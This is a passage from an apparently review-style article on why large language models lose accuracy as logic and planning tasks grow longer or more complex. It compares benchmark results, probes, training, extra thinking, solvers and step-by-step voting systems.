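| 4 | 98.5 / 98.0 | 96.5 / 92.5 | 100 / 95.0 |
| 16 | 99.5 / 100 | 99.0 / 97.0 | 94.0 / 79.5 |
| 64 | 97.0 / 95.0 | 98.0 / 95.5 | 84.5 / 73.5 |
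| 256 | 89.5 / 86.0 | 92.0 / 78.0 | 71.0 / 61.0 |
| 1,024 | 77.5 / 68.5 | 76.0 / 68.0 | 59.0 / 56.0 |

*Diagnostic evaluation of logical reasoning capability of large language models* (Jiang, 2025) reports the same decline in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on an earlier version of the test.

### Which changes of wording matter

Shuffling the sentences into a new order made almost no difference to GPT-4.1 or GPT-5. Replacing every "in front of" sentence with the matching "behind" sentence lowered their accuracy by 9 and 12 points, respectively.

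The choice of relation mattered more. With "left" and "right" in place of "in front of" and "behind", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original wording fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, and it answered "yes" 78% of the time. The same change raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy from 81.4% to 86.2%, so a ranking of the models depends on which words the test uses.

Invented words gave mixed results. Qwen3.5-27B scored 87.1% on "more zorbic than" and "less zorbic than", where "more" and "less" still show that the phrases are opposites. With the invented directions "vorpward of" and "morpward of", it scored 54.6% on the reworded questions, close to guessing, even though the prompt explained that the two were opposites. In *DecompSR*, McPheat, Kaur and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in stories about the positions of objects on a grid. Changing the objects' names made little difference to GPT-4o, but invented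 direction words cut its accuracy on one-step questions from 99% to 37%.

A model can also use a cue that the designers didn't intend. Each prompt in the queue test starts with a list of the people's names, and an early version listed them in queue order. Qwen3.5-27B scored 90.5% on that version and 77.3% after Jiang and Zhai shuffled the list.

### More thinking on the same queues

GPT-5.4, a reasoning model from 2026, lost almost no accuracy up to 1,024 people when it could think at length:

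| Thinking effort | 4 to 1,024 people, original / reworded (%) | 2,048 people, original / reworded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 / 82.6 | 67.0 / 67.5 |
| Low | 97.7 / 96.9 | 64.5 / 53.0 |
| Medium | 99.4 / 98.8 | 85.0 / 61.5 |
| High | 99.9 / 99.4 | 94.0 / 65.0 |

Jiang and Zhai don't attribute the 29-point gap between wordings at 2,048 people to length alone, because the rewording also changed at that size. In the shorter queues, the reworded sentences all described neighbours towards one end, but at 2,048 people they were scattered along the whole queue. Scattering them in the shorter queues, with thinking off, lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on reworded questions from 82.6% to 74.9%. The original wording didn't change in this way, so its drop to 94% is better evidence that length matters.

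No answer at 2,048 people hit the output limit, but the amount of thinking may still have contributed to the problem. In queues of up to 1,024 people, which averaged 227 people, GPT-5.4 at high effort wrote about 9 thinking tokens per person on original questions and 15 on reworded ones. At 2,048 people it wrote 7 and 8, so it wrote about half as much per person on the reworded questions as it had in the shorter queues. At low effort it wrote only 910 tokens on the reworded version, too few to go through 2,048 names. Its answers to the two wordings matched 82.5% of the time, but in about a third of all pairs both were wrong.

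Qwen3.5-27B failed differently when it was allowed to think. Nearly all of its lost accuracy came from reaching its 24,000-token limit before finishing, which happened more often on the reworded questions. Of the answers it finished, 100% on the original questions and 99.6% on the reworded ones were correct. With unfinished answers counted as wrong, its scores were 87.0% and 79.1%.

### What a longer queue makes harder

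A longer queue doesn't necessarily require more inference steps, because the question always concerns the two ends, and a person at an end appears in only one sentence. If that sentence puts Amy in front of Bob, then Amy must be first, and so in front of Dan. A solver who notices this needs only one sentence out of a thousand. Jiang and Zhai point out this shortcut themselves and say that the test doesn't isolate multi-step inference. GPT-4.1's decline could come from trouble finding one sentence in a long text, or from trying to follow the whole chain without writing anything down.

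A second version of their test has no such shortcut. The prompt contains between 4 and 128 rules about invented words, such as "if a and b, then c", and the model must decide whether a goal follows. Accuracy fell much sooner. GPT-4.1 got both wordings right on 90% of pairs with four rules and 39.5% with sixteen. By 32 rules, all eight models were within four points of chance on the original wording. Prompt length can't explain this fall, because GPT-4.1 still got 77.5% on the much longer prompts with 1,024 people. However, the models answered directly, and longer rule lists also had deeper proofs and more distractors.

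Jiang and Zhai also used a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the correct answer from the internal activity of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. On short queues the probe was almost perfect, although the model answered "yes" to nearly everything, so the model had the information but did not use it. On reworded questions, the probe's score fell from 0.98 with 16 people to 0.54 with 256, where 0.5 is guessing. The model may never have computed the answer for long queues, although a different kind of probe might have found it.

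### Easy tasks made longer

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, tried to make problems more tedious without making them harder. In their word-counting task, GPT-4o always succeeded when counting one word in a short paragraph, but only 30% of the time when counting six words in a longer one. OpenAI's o1 scored at least 95% on all of these, but below 40% when it had to count three or more words in texts of 2,000 words or longer. Counting needs no search, so this is an example of accuracy falling with the amount of work alone.

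Their other tasks isolate the effect of input size less well. Planning a trip through eight of twenty cities within a budget, for example, is a search problem, which itself gets harder as cities are added. DeepSeek's R1 solved 90% of the problems at the smallest size and 5% at the largest, while o1 fell from 100% to 75%.

Adding irrelevant sentences is a better test because the calculation stays the same. In one set of arithmetic stories, 60 such sentences lowered R1's score from 75% to 50% and o1's from 50% to 45%. Each setting had only 20 problems, so o1's five-point drop is a difference of one problem.

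Malek and colleagues' figures don't consistently support their claim that models do best on logic formulas written with single letters and worst on those with random 20-character names. On the longest formulas, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 82% with either kind of name. R1 scored 15% on the shortest formulas with every kind of name, below the 25% that guessing would give, but 82% on the longest ones written with letters. Something other than logic, perhaps the format of its answers, probably caused the low scores.

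### Famous puzzles made trivial

The same paper includes 97 well-known puzzles that the researchers edited until the answer was obvious. In one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all end up the same colour, though proving this takes some ingenuity. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

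Every model did worse on the easy, edited versions of the puzzles than on the originals. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 75% to 20%, o1's from 87% to 60%, and o3's from 88% to 74%. Many wrong answers followed the solution to the original puzzle almost exactly.

Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles with new settings, turning the chameleons into football fans who change teams, to check whether the familiar wording was responsible. All nine models improved by 5 to 19 points. For these 64 puzzles, o1 solved 77% of the originals, 50% of the easy versions and 59% of the rewritten easy versions. The resemblance to a famous puzzle therefore explains some of its failures, but o1 still did worse on the rewritten easy puzzles than on the hard originals. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the newer ones did better.

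### Sentence structure and real-world content

Complicated sentences might also cause errors. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Syntactic Blind Spots*, tested five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. The questions that models got wrong had higher scores for grammatical complexity, most clearly on GSM8K, a set of multi-step problems. When another model rewrote the failed GSM8K questions in the style of ones the tested model had solved, accuracy rose by 4 to 12 points.

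Both results are weaker than they look. The complexity score includes a count of a question's nouns, verbs and numbers, so a problem with more quantities and steps scores higher even if its sentences are simple. Williamson and colleagues rewrote only the questions that had been answered incorrectly, so accuracy could not fall. In Jiang and Zhai's queue test, rewording corrected 314 of GPT-5 Mini's 1,800 answers and made 278 others wrong. If they had reworded only the questions it first got wrong, they would have reported a gain of 17 percentage points instead of 2.

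In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) changed the logical form of rules but kept their meaning. For example, "If Ann is a grandparent, she has an invitation" could become "Ann is not a grandparent, or she has an invitation". This changed between 21% and 38% of answers from o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next, about 20 points more than running the same prompt twice did. Accuracy fell by up to 20 points.

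Extra negations make rules harder to read, which could explain this fall in accuracy. Liu and colleagues therefore compared two sets of rewritten rules that were both awkward to read. From one set to the other, o3's answers changed from right to wrong on 12.5% of questions and from wrong to right on 10.8%. As with GPT-5 Mini, the wording affected which questions o3 failed much more than how many it failed.

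Real-world content had a large effect in Hua, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Logic*. They took logical templates at four levels of difficulty and wrote each one both with letters ("if A or B, then C") and as a short story about a subject such as health or religion. The scores below are F1 scores, which are similar to accuracy and would be about 33 for guessing. The story columns average nine subjects:

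| Level | GPT-4o, letters | GPT-4o, stories | Llama 3.1 8B, letters | Llama 3.1 8B, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 82 | 78 | 85 |
| 2 | 99 | 68 | 52 | 70 |
| 3 | 92 | 54 | 51 | 56 |
| 4 | 84 | 46 | 45 | 49 |

As complexity rises, GPT-4o's accuracy stays fairly flat on problems written with letters but falls steeply on stories with identical logic. Yet Llama 3.1 8B, a far weaker model, did slightly better than GPT-4o on the stories at every level. Such different models seem unlikely to lose accuracy at the same rate because of the same weakness in reading. Another possibility is that some of the stories, which a language model wrote, don't quite match the meaning of their templates, although human reviewers judged that at least 96% of a sample did.

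*LogicSkills* (2026) found almost no effect of content when models judged whether arguments were valid. They scored 83.0% on arguments in ordinary English and 84.4% on arguments in a language of nonsense words. Unfamiliar content therefore doesn't always lower accuracy, and the size of the effect seems to depend on how the questions are written.

### How much of the fall comes from reading

McPheat and colleagues came closest to measuring reading errors separately. Each of their stories describes a path across a grid, one sentence per step, and asks where one object lies relative to another. In one experiment the models answered the question themselves. In another they only translated the sentences into formal facts, and a solver did the reasoning.

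On ten-step stories, o4-mini answered 52% of the questions correctly by itself, but about 90% of its translations led the solver to the right answer. For GPT-4o the figures were 21% and 90%. Misreading could therefore explain wrong answers to only about a tenth of the questions at this length, and most of the loss came from combining the steps. The comparison is approximate because the translation test also included stories with irrelevant sentences.

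Longer stories gave the models more chances to make reading errors. The share of o4-mini's translations that led to the right answer was about 80% at 20 steps, 70% at 50 and 50% at 100. A constant error rate of 0.7% per sentence would give 87%, 70% and 50%, so the compounding formula fits the reading errors fairly well. GPT-4o's share fell to 20% at 100 steps, a faster drop than a constant rate would predict.

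Reading errors therefore explain little of the drop in accuracy on short, dense problems such as the 32-rule prompts, but they could explain much of it on texts with hundreds of sentences. SLR-Bench's hardest items contain about 2,000 facts in a fixed formal notation, which should be easier to read than varied English, and a model can still find the right rule after misreading some of them. However, a model that misread a few facts in every thousand would often start its search from a wrong description of the trains.

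## Attempts to prevent the fall

Researchers have tried to maintain accuracy on harder levels by letting models think for longer, making them larger, training them on graded items, giving the search to a conventional program and splitting long tasks into single steps. The results are evidence about why accuracy falls. If small mistakes add up over many steps, checking each step should help a lot. If the search is too large for a language model, a search program should stay accurate at levels where the model fails. A remedy that raises accuracy by about the same amount at every level probably fixes a problem that has little to do with complexity.

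### Longer thinking

The *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* lists several models at more than one effort setting, so the amount of thinking changes while the model stays the same. These are the results for three of them, including GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, which are smaller versions of GPT-5:

| Model | Effort | Tokens per item | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
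| GPT-5 Mini | Low | 1,200 | 85 | 26 | 8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Medium | 4,900 | 98 | 50 | 23 |
| GPT-5 Mini | High | 13,100 | 100 | 74 | 44 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Low | 900 | 68 | 9 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medium | 4,700 | 89 | 26 | 5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | High | 18,700 | 97 | 58 | 15 |
| GPT-5 Nano | Low | 1,100 | 48 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | Medium | 6,200 | 74 | 12 | 3 |
| GPT-5 Nano | High | 15,700 | 79 | 21 | 4 |

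More thinking delayed GPT-5 Mini's loss of accuracy but did not prevent it. At low effort, the model already lost accuracy on the easy tier. At high effort, it solved every easy item, but its accuracy fell by 26 points between the easy and medium tiers and by another 30 between medium and hard. Similarly, GPT-5.4 stayed almost perfect on queues of 1,024 people once it could think at length, but lost accuracy at 2,048.

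GPT-5 Nano gained much less on the upper tiers. At high effort it scored slightly below GPT-5 Mini at low effort, although it wrote 13 times as many tokens. Some of its reasoning ended in shortcut answers, which the leaderboard counts as wrong, but longer reasoning doesn't make a weak model perform like a strong one.

Helff and colleagues argued in the first SLR-Bench paper that extra thinking brings diminishing and sometimes negative returns. Their main example is o4-mini, which solved 52% of medium items at its standard setting and 40% at high effort. But it wrote only 16% more tokens at high effort, and its accuracy rose on the other three tiers, including from 13% to 21% on the hard tier. The 52% may be an outlier, since a later run on the leaderboard also gave 40%. GPT-5 Mini shows no plateau on the hard tier, where it gained 15 points from low to medium effort and 21 from medium to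 high.

Reasoning makes models more expensive to run, though prices have dropped quickly. Running all 1,000 items cost $20 with GPT-4o, $207 with o3 and $365 with o1. GPT-5 Mini nearly matched o3's score on the hard tier at high effort, which cost $28, compared with $4 at low effort.

Extra attempts are another way to use more computation. In tests by Naik and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b made up to 32 independent attempts at each item and did about as well on the medium and hard tiers as it does on the leaderboard in a single attempt at high effort, which used a twelfth of the tokens. The comparison is rough because the leaderboard's judge is stricter and Naik and colleagues don't state the effort setting. But the result suggests that most failures on the hard tier are not random slips. If gpt-oss-120b's 5% chance of success at medium effort had applied equally to every hard item, 32 attempts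 would have solved about 80% of them.

### Little or no written working

Some models can also answer with almost no written reasoning. At its default setting, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote about 600 tokens per SLR-Bench item and solved 66% of the basic tier and 3% of the easy tier. At high effort it wrote 18,400 tokens per item and solved 99% of the basic tier and 75% of the easy tier, but only 15% of the medium tier and 2% of the hard tier.

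Zhang and colleagues got a different result with Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model from 2024. They gave it true, false or uncertain questions, graded by their complexity score, and asked for either an answer alone or step-by-step working first. Working raised accuracy from 61% to 76% on the simplest third of the scale and from 50% to 58% on the middle band. It made almost no difference on the most complex band (38.6% against 39.4%), and guessing would give 33%. They describe the gain as nearly uniform across levels, which doesn't match these figures.

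If a network can do only a fixed amount of computation before each token, writing out its reasoning should help most on items that need many steps in sequence. In this test it helped least on those items. This may be because the models in Zhang and colleagues' tests wrote only short answers. A model not trained in long reasoning may write too little to solve a hard item, or may make an early mistake and never go back to it.

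### Larger models

Helff and colleagues conclude that larger models bring only limited gains on SLR-Bench. Among Meta's Llama base models, the Logical Reasoning Level (out of 20) was 0 at one billion parameters, 0.7 at three billion, 3.6 at eight billion and 5.9 at 70 billion. Nearly all of this improvement was on the two lowest tiers. The 70-billion model solved 24% of easy items and none of the medium ones. GPT-4.5, a very large base model from early 2025, solved 47% of easy items and 5% of medium ones, but it cost $576 to run, more than any reasoning model in the paper.

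The conclusion applies to models that answer directly. Size makes more difference among reasoning models, as these results from the leaderboard show:

| Model | Billions of parameters | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 4 | 68 | 9 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 9 | 76 | 16 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 27 | 94 | 37 | 9 |
| gpt-oss, high effort | 20 | 81 | 26 | 2 |
| gpt-oss, high effort | 120 | 97 | 58 | 15 |

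The smaller gpt-oss model wrote almost twice as many tokens as the larger one but did worse on every tier, so writing too little reasoning does not explain its weaker results.

A larger model isn't always better on hard items. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters beat the 32-billion version overall, 70.2% to 68.3%, and was ahead in the fifth, seventh and eighth bins. The team ran the open models in compressed form to save memory, which may have affected some sizes more than others. In the Gemma 3 family, larger models were more accurate in the middle of the scale. Accuracy in the fifth bin was 38%, 56%, 62% and 70% for models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters.

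### Training on graded items

Helff and colleagues also used SLR-Bench to train Llama 3.1 8B. They trained it on thousands of items from separate training sets, ordered from the lowest level to the highest, to produce each item's hidden rule. The training included no written reasoning, so the model learned to answer directly. None of the test rules appeared in the training data.

| Tier | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
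|---|---|---|
| Basic | 61 | 96 |
| Easy | 10 | 56 |
| Medium | 1 | 20 |
| Hard | 0 | 5 |

The trained model had a Logical Reasoning Level of 8.8, above GPT-4.5's 7.3, although it was far smaller and did not write out its reasoning. Part of the early fall in base models must come from unfamiliarity with the task. The trained model may have become better at finding rules, or it may have learned what kinds of rule the generator tends to produce, because the same generator produced the training and test items. In either case, after training, accuracy began to fall several levels later but still fell steeply.

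The experiment doesn't show that the easy-to-hard order mattered, because Helff and colleagues didn't train a second copy on the same items in random order. They also tested the trained model on other benchmarks, and all twelve reported scores rose. The largest gains were in high-school statistics (43% to 60%) and computer science (61% to 75%), two subjects from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge whose overall score rose by only 2.8 points. The score on LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning, rose from 30.1% to 31.0%. If the model had acquired a general skill in logic, its LogiQA score should have risen more than its statistics score.

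The gain on the hard tier could mean that practice on lower tiers carries over to higher ones. According to the paper's appendix, training used only the basic, easy and medium tiers because long prompts didn't fit in memory. But the appendix also gives a total of about 17,000 training examples, and those three tiers hold only about 13,000, so training may have included some hard items. The gain is also small, at about a dozen items out of 250.

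Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether training at one level of complexity carries over to others, by training Qwen2.5-7B on one band of complexity at a time. Training on only low- or medium-complexity items did not improve accuracy on the most complex items and sometimes reduced it. Training on only the most complex items improved accuracy on those items but reduced it on simpler ones. In the 2020 RuleTaker study, by contrast, a network trained on questions of up to three steps also did well on five-step ones. The RuleTaker items used simple templated sentences, and a five-step question repeated the same kind of step. Zhang and colleagues' more complex items also use more kinds of logical operator, which training on simple items may not cover.

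The researchers' own training method has two stages. In the first, they train one copy of the model on problems in ordinary English and another on the same problems in logical notation, average the two sets of weights, and train the resulting model on paired examples. In the second, the model trains on easy items until its accuracy stops improving, then on easy and medium items together, and finally on easy, medium and hard items. Moving from easy to hard without keeping the earlier items gave 56.6% overall accuracy, against 65.0% for the full method, because the model forgot what it had learned on easy items.

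| Qwen2.5-7B | Low complexity (%) | Medium (%) | High (%) | All items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only, before training | 60.6 | 49.8 | 38.6 | 49.6 |
| Answer only, after training | 60.9 | 50.2 | 41.6 | 50.9 |
| Step-by-step, before training | 75.5 | 58.4 | 39.4 | 57.7 |
| Step-by-step, after training | 84.0 | 64.2 | 46.8 | 65.0 |

Training barely improved direct answers but added 6 to 9 points to answers the model worked out step by step. Gains were largest on the most complex items for only one prompting method, although Zhang and colleagues report this pattern for three, including step-by-step prompting. With step-by-step prompting, the gain was 8.5 points on the simplest band and 7.4 on the most complex. The trained model also gained between 3.5 and 5.6 points on three other logic benchmarks and lost one point on a fourth.

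The onset of the fall did not move, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the fall is a built-in property of current models that training can't remove. Their evidence is too weak to support this, because they trained a small model for a single pass through the data and adjusted only a small set of added weights. On SLR-Bench, the onset shifted for a model of about the same size after more practice on a narrower task. Zhang and colleagues' result shows that a modest amount of training can raise accuracy on hard items without changing the shape of the curve.

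### Telling the model which procedure to use

A model may also fail because it uses the wrong method. Showing that a logical formula has a solution only requires finding one, but showing that it has none requires ruling out every possibility, usually by splitting the problem into cases and finding a contradiction in each. In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, Sourav and Balwani (2026) studied this difference in five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, at difficulty levels where each model succeeded only some of the time.

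Llama3-70B was correct on 53% of formulas with a solution and 16% of those without one. In 80% of its completed answers to formulas without a solution, it wrongly reported finding one. In its written reasoning, it mostly proposed and checked assignments and seldom looked for contradictions. Sourav and Balwani then changed the prompt to tell the model to split into cases, follow the consequences of each, look for contradictions, and report a solution only after checking a complete assignment. Accuracy on formulas without a solution rose from 13.3% to 85.0%.

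Such a large gain from a few sentences of instruction means that the model's first score was far below what it could do. But the score on these formulas depends only on the verdict, and nobody checked whether the model's argument was a valid proof. A prompt that made the model more likely to answer "no solution" would raise this score even without improving its reasoning.

Pseudocode for the Tower of Hanoi did not produce a similar gain in the Apple tests, where the models could probably already produce the method without help. Instructions seem to help when a model is using the wrong procedure.

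### Programs that do the searching

Naik and colleagues used a conventional program for the search on SLR-Bench. They collected gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning on about 100 items, both successes and failures, and gave it to a coding agent, a language model that writes, runs and corrects code. The agent used this reasoning to write a general search program for the benchmark. It could test its drafts with the judge but never saw the hidden rules. The finished program runs without a language model, and gpt-oss-120b attempts only the items that the program fails to solve.

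| Method | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b with feedback, up to 32 rounds | 99.6 | 84.4 | 34.4 | $17.43 |
| Program by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4 | 48.4 | 46.8 | $4.01 |
| Program first, then gpt-oss-120b with feedback | 99.6 | 88.8 | 58.0 | $14.91 |

The language model loses 50 points between the medium and hard tiers, while the program loses fewer than two. The program is weak on the easy tier, where the language model solves nearly everything. That tier is the first where a language model helped write some of the hidden rules, and many of those rules involve counting or comparing cars. A program that mainly combines simple conditions would probably miss most of them.

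The program solved about 36% of the hard items that the model failed even with 32 rounds of feedback, which is good evidence that search limits the model on those items. Together, the program and the model still failed on 42% of the tier. The program may have had a small advantage, because the items used to develop it came from the benchmark.

The ability to write code isn't enough. Naik and colleagues also ran a coding agent on each item separately, using Qwen3.6-35B with up to 100 steps per item. It solved 14.8% of the hard tier and cost $243. The agent used a smaller model than gpt-oss-120b, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a good search method matters more than being able to run code. Finding such a method also involves luck. On PBEBench-Hard, where the task is to find an ordered list of text replacements that turns one set of words into another, three programs that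 the same agent wrote from the same material solved between 52% and 75% of the items.

The PBEBench-Hard benchmark is also graded, with items that range from 2 to 20 replacements. On items with 14 to 17 replacements, gpt-oss-120b solved fewer than 47% in up to 32 attempts, while the programs solved 55% to 70%.

### Translating for a solver

Conventional solvers can do deduction, so the model only has to translate the problem into a form they accept. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models…*, compared this approach with written reasoning alone. On three older benchmarks, including five-step questions from PrOntoQA and ProofWriter, the strongest models of 2025 scored about 96% to 100% with either method, and the solver added less than one percentage point on average. The solver lowered accuracy when a model translated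 poorly. GPT-5 Nano, for example, scored 99% on ProofWriter with written reasoning and 45% with the solver.

Wang and colleagues then generated harder questions, with 300 at each of five depths. Each asks whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. The model was probably GPT-5, since the errors they went on to analyse were GPT-5's. The last two columns of the table leave out the questions whose correct answer is "uncertain":

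| Inference steps | Written reasoning (%) | Solver (%) | Written reasoning, true or false only (%) | Solver, true or false only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95 | 96 | 93 | 94 |
| 3–5 | 90 | 91 | 83 | 85 |
| 6–9 | 79 | 84 | 67 | 75 |
| 10–13 | 67 | 75 | 51 | 63 |
| 14–17 | 59 | 74 | 36 | 57 |

Overall accuracy hides much of the decline. At 14 to 17 steps, the model with written reasoning still got 94% of the "uncertain" questions right, probably because "uncertain" is also the natural answer when it can't find a proof. On questions that have a proof or a disproof, accuracy fell from 93% to 36%.

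The solver reduced this loss by about a third. Its inferences are always valid, so the remaining loss comes from the model's translation of the premises. The model has to define each property once and use it consistently, and one mismatch can break the chain of inference. The solver then can't prove the statement either way and returns "uncertain". Longer chains have more premises, so a mismatch can occur in more places.

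Wang and colleagues generated the questions from logical formulas, which suits a solver, so they call the solver's measured advantage an upper bound. They also discarded any question on which a language model and the solver disagreed. This removed faulty questions, but it must also have removed some sound ones that were too hard for a language model, so the real decline in accuracy is probably steeper than the table shows.

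Four language models classified 169 mistakes in GPT-5's written reasoning, and the kinds of mistakes changed with depth. Invented facts accounted for 8 of the 15 errors on the shallowest questions but only 2 of the 40 on the deepest. Of the other errors on the deepest questions, 33 were faulty inferences or misread premises and 5 were empty or incoherent answers, which appeared only on questions with more than five steps.

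### One step at a time, with a vote

The most complete success in preventing the fall in accuracy comes from splitting a task into single steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes a system called MAKER that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The accuracy of the reasoning models that Apple tested had collapsed at eight or nine discs. MAKER asks for one move per call and gives the model only the information needed for that move. It also discards badly formatted answers, on the theory that they are more likely to contain a wrong move. In the paper's tests, relatively small models without reasoning training were good enough.

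MAKER puts every move to a vote. It keeps asking for the next move until one answer is ahead of every other by k votes. Suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that all the wrong votes go to the same wrong move, which is the worst case. The chance that the right move wins is then:

P(correct move) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

The chance of finishing the whole puzzle is this number multiplied by itself once for every move. For 20 discs it gives:

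| Votes that are wrong | Lead of 2 (%) | Lead of 3 (%) | Lead of 4 (%) | Lead of 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 35 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 0 | 34 | 99 | 100 |
| 1 in 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98 |

If one vote in 100 is wrong, requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote cuts the remaining error rate by a factor of 99. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves, so one more vote of lead is enough to cover six more discs. The cost still doubles with every disc, because every move needs its own calls, but accuracy need not fall. This is strong evidence that accumulated mistakes caused most of the collapse on Tower of Hanoi.

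The calculation relies on the right answer being more common than any wrong one at every step. *LEAD* shows that this isn't true in Checker Jumping. In Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate stayed at or below 8% on every move with up to 12 discs. In Checker Jumping, it was close to zero on most moves but above 50% on a few when there were 12 or more checkers of each colour. If a model gets a move wrong more often than right, adding votes makes the wrong move more likely to win.

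*LEAD*'s remedy is to ask for the next eight moves instead of one. A bad move often leads to trouble a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to notice and correct it. The system first takes a simple vote on the next move, and only if the votes disagree does it collect eight-move plans, starting from both the current position and the one before. It then counts what each plan proposes for the current move. Every method had the winning strategy in the prompt, and the first two models in the table ran at low effort:

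| Model | Checkers of each colour | One move per call (%) | With voting (%) | With voting and eight-move plans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 0 | 100 | 84 |
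| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

With the plans, o4-mini could handle at least two more checkers before its accuracy fell. With voting alone, GPT-5.2 solved nearly every puzzle with 14 or 16 checkers but few or none with 13, 15 or 17. That pattern would arise if the model misread a few particular positions that come up only when the number of checkers is odd, but not from a general limit on complexity. Different models also made errors on largely different moves, which suggests that a vote among several models might work better than a vote among copies of one. Longer plans have a drawback too, because o4-mini became slightly less accurate on the easy moves when it had to predict eight at once.

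Both systems need someone to divide the task into steps first. That is easy for Hanoi, where the next move depends only on the current position, but much harder for problems like those in SLR-Bench, where most of the work is finding out what to try. Voting on complete answers is still possible without such steps, but it helped GPT-4o only a little on the zebra puzzles.
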